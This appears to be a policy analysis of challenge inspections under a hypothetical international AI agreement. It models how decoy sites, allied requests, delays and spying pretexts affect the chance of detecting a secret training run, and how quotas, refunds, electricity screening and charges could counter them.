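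Electricity records are a promising way to screen sites. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about as much power as 20 American households and does so day and night, whereas most businesses use much less at night. Parshall found that only six of 796 larger buildings in a measured sample had a load as steady as a cluster's. This check would also rule out a decoy that looks suspicious on a satellite image but uses little power.

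Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, the electricity company compared readings from meters and power lines to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, and reports that the company cut annual theft by more than 80%. But the company was working on its own network, while a foreign inspectorate would depend on readings that the suspected state could falsify.

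Live video could spare inspectors visits to some of the remaining sites. Avellar and Grunewald describe a walkthrough in which local staff carry a camera and follow an inspector's unpredictable instructions. An honest factory owner could use a walkthrough to avoid a visit. A state that wanted inspectors to visit its decoy could refuse the walkthrough, and a state hiding a real cluster might send AI-generated video. A walkthrough should therefore lower a site's priority without ruling out a visit.

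Charges add little to detection here, but they matter when the chance of detection is too low to deter a violator. If the violator stands to lose as much as it might gain, a 69% chance of being caught is already enough to deter it. If it could gain four times as much as it would lose, deterrence requires an 80% chance, which the full combination provides in January but not in July. A charge on each proven decoy could make up some of the July shortfall.

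### A few convincing decoys

Suppose the violator has only 20 decoys, but they always pass screening and inspectors can never prove that anyone staged them. Refunds and screening then have no effect, and the simplest rules perform best if the quota is still full.

| Rules | 90-day run starting in January | 90-day run starting in July, after earlier decoys have used up the visits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | 86% | 0% |
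| Refunds and portions | 29% | 19% |
| Full combination | 26% | 17% |

The full combination does slightly worse than refunds and portions alone because screening wrongly clears the real site one time in ten. If inspectors found that screening had ruled out almost no sites, they could ignore its results and choose among all 21.

Holding more visits in reserve would help in January but leave fewer for each later quarter. The quota could also grow with the number of sites that remain suspect after screening. If the agreement added one visit for every two such sites, up to ten extra visits a year, inspectors facing 20 convincing decoys would have 16 visits in the first quarter and a 69% chance of finding the run. This applies the American idea of 1961, a variable quota with a ceiling, after screening instead of before it. Screening would remove most cheap decoys, so they would add few visits.

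Cost will sometimes limit the use of convincing decoys. A decoy that had to draw 10 megawatts for 90 days would use about $2.2 million of electricity, assuming a price of ten cents a kilowatt-hour. By the earlier calculation for a fixed quota, decoys at that price are worthwhile only if the violation is worth at least about $300 million. A government that expected the violation to give it a decisive lead in AI would value it at far more. A state might also have real factories that already look suspicious, which would serve as decoys at no extra cost.

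Charges can still apply without proof of intent if they depend on conduct. An agreement could require states to give notice of any new site that draws more than, say, one megawatt around the clock, and charge states that fail to do so. A state that gave notice of a lawful factory would owe nothing, even if the factory closely resembled a data centre.

### Allies who use up the visits

A host's allies can defeat all three sets of rules by requesting visits and finding nothing. Under the fixed quota, they could use all 18 visits in January. If the quota is released in quarterly portions, they have to request visits before rivals do every quarter, which gives rivals more chances to get a visit but does not guarantee one. Refunds do not help, because an ally has no reason to report a decoy.

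Screening helps only if someone other than the requesting state reviews the evidence. Even then, the host could stage a decoy for an ally to find, and the ally's request would look well founded.

The problem does not arise in an agreement between two countries, since each has the other's whole quota to itself. In a larger agreement, negotiators could set aside some visits for states outside the host's bloc. If those states were guaranteed two of each quarter's four visits and both visits in the reserve, they would have four visits available for a run starting in January. Under the full combination of rules, those four visits would give them a 69% chance of finding the run among 89 cheap decoys.

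It would be hard to decide who counts as an ally. The CFE Treaty defined its two groups of states in the text, but the eastern group soon dissolved. A limit on how many visits any one state may use is easier to apply, but a host with several allies could get round it by splitting the visits among them. Setting visits aside for rivals also gives more access to the states most likely to spy.

### A state that refuses or delays

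All three sets of rules should include the CFE rule that a refused or obstructed visit does not count against the quota. The rule can't force a host to admit inspectors, but it would keep the visit available. Unused visits also have to carry over from one quarter to the next, because otherwise a host could make them expire by stalling until the quarter ended.

Delay does more harm at AI sites than at a missile base because the training run continues in the meantime. Suppose screening has left ten sites and the host takes five days to admit the team to each one, about as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If each inspection then takes four days, visiting all ten sites in turn takes 90 days, as long as the whole run. If the host had to admit the team within 24 hours, as in MIRI's draft, the ten sites would take 50 days. Naming several sites at once and sending more teams would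 also shorten the total time.

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusing an inspection as a procedural violation, and that governments could presume the refusal hides a real violation, as they do with nuclear weapons. The penalty would still depend on what other governments were willing to do.

Another option is to require a suspected run to stop while the host delays inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a rule in MIRI's draft under which operators would switch off monitored chips whenever inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing. Negotiators could extend this rule to suspected sites by requiring a host that delays access to cut the site's power until inspectors are inside. Readings from the local grid could show whether the host had cut the power, provided inspectors trusted the measurements. A hospital or a steelworks could not safely comply,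 so the rule would need exceptions, and a violator might choose to hide at an exempt site.

Stricter rules against refusing inspections make decoys more attractive, as they would have under the CFE Treaty. Conversely, if screening and charges made decoys no longer worthwhile, a violator might go back to refusing. An agreement that strengthened only one of these defences would mostly change how violators evade inspection.

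### Suspicion as a pretext for spying

An inspecting state could pretend to suspect a site to get a look at the chips, software or military work inside. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

The fixed quota gives an honest host the best protection, with at most 18 visits a year. Refunds weaken that protection because, without a ceiling, an inspecting state could call every empty site a decoy, keep one team in the country all year and visit 91 sites. The ceiling of 36 prevents this and hardly restricts inspectors in the main example, where screening leaves only about ten sites to visit. An independent body, not the inspecting state, should decide whether a site was a decoy.

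Releasing the annual quota in portions is one of the few rules that protect both sides, though it helps the host mainly early in the year. In January the inspecting state can use only six of its 18 visits, even during a military crisis or just before the release of an important new model. But unused visits carry over, so a state that had saved them all could send 18 teams in October. The agreement should therefore also limit how many teams a host must admit at once, as the CFE Treaty did.

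Screening requires a state to show evidence before it sends inspectors, which makes it harder to invent a suspicion. But detailed electricity records and video from inside a building also reveal secrets, and the inspecting state could collect them without using any of its visits. The agreement would need to limit requests for such data too.

Other safeguards limit what inspectors learn on site. Baker and colleagues recommend technology that analyses sensitive data without revealing it, and approval from several parties before anyone acts on the results. An inspector looking for a hidden cluster mainly needs to know whether the building contains AI chips, roughly how many, and whether they match the register. The team would need to examine what the chips had been computing only if the chips were undeclared.

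Some checks need no visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking an operator to deliver randomly chosen chips, identified by serial number, to an embassy or a similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This would show that the chips were still in the country without letting a foreign inspector into the data centre. It would not show which building the chips came from, so it is better suited to detecting smuggling across borders than a secret domestic site.

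### What changes with the numbers

The calendar limit depends heavily on how long a visit takes and how long the run lasts. The table shows the chance that one team finds the run among 90 sites if inspectors can prove every decoy and refunds are unlimited.

| Length of the run | Two days per site | Four days per site | Eight days per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 50% | 24% | 12% |
| Four and a half months | 76% | 38% | 19% |
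| Nine months | 100% | 76% | 38% |
| Two years | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If an agreement slows AI progress enough to make two-year runs worthwhile, refunds alone could be enough against a patient violator. At any of these speeds, one team is too slow to catch a 90-day run, so inspectors would need more teams or a shorter list of sites.

Adding inspection teams helps only if the quota leaves visits for them to make. When inspectors can prove that half the decoys are decoys, a quota of six allows about 12 visits, which one team can complete in 48 days. A second team would finish the work sooner but wouldn't raise the chance of finding the run above 13%. Before hiring more inspectors, an inspectorate should work out whether it will run out of visits or days first.

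The full combination's advantage depends on the real site passing screening more often than the decoys do. If the real site passed 10% of the time and decoys passed 50%, the chance of finding a 90-day run would fall to about 3%, lower than under either of the simpler sets of rules.

All the percentages also assume that inspectors recognise the violation when they reach it. If they recognised it only half the time, the full combination's 84% would fall to 42%. Missed violations are a realistic worry at data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an AI auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits, hardware testing and continuous monitoring to detect active deception. The framework's designers judged that level not yet feasible.

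Three results do not depend on the exact figures. Once decoys have used up a fixed quota, inspectors have no chance of finding a training run that starts and ends before the quota renews. Refunds do not help when inspectors cannot prove that a site was a decoy. However visits are counted, inspectors will not find a training run in a building that the host never opens.
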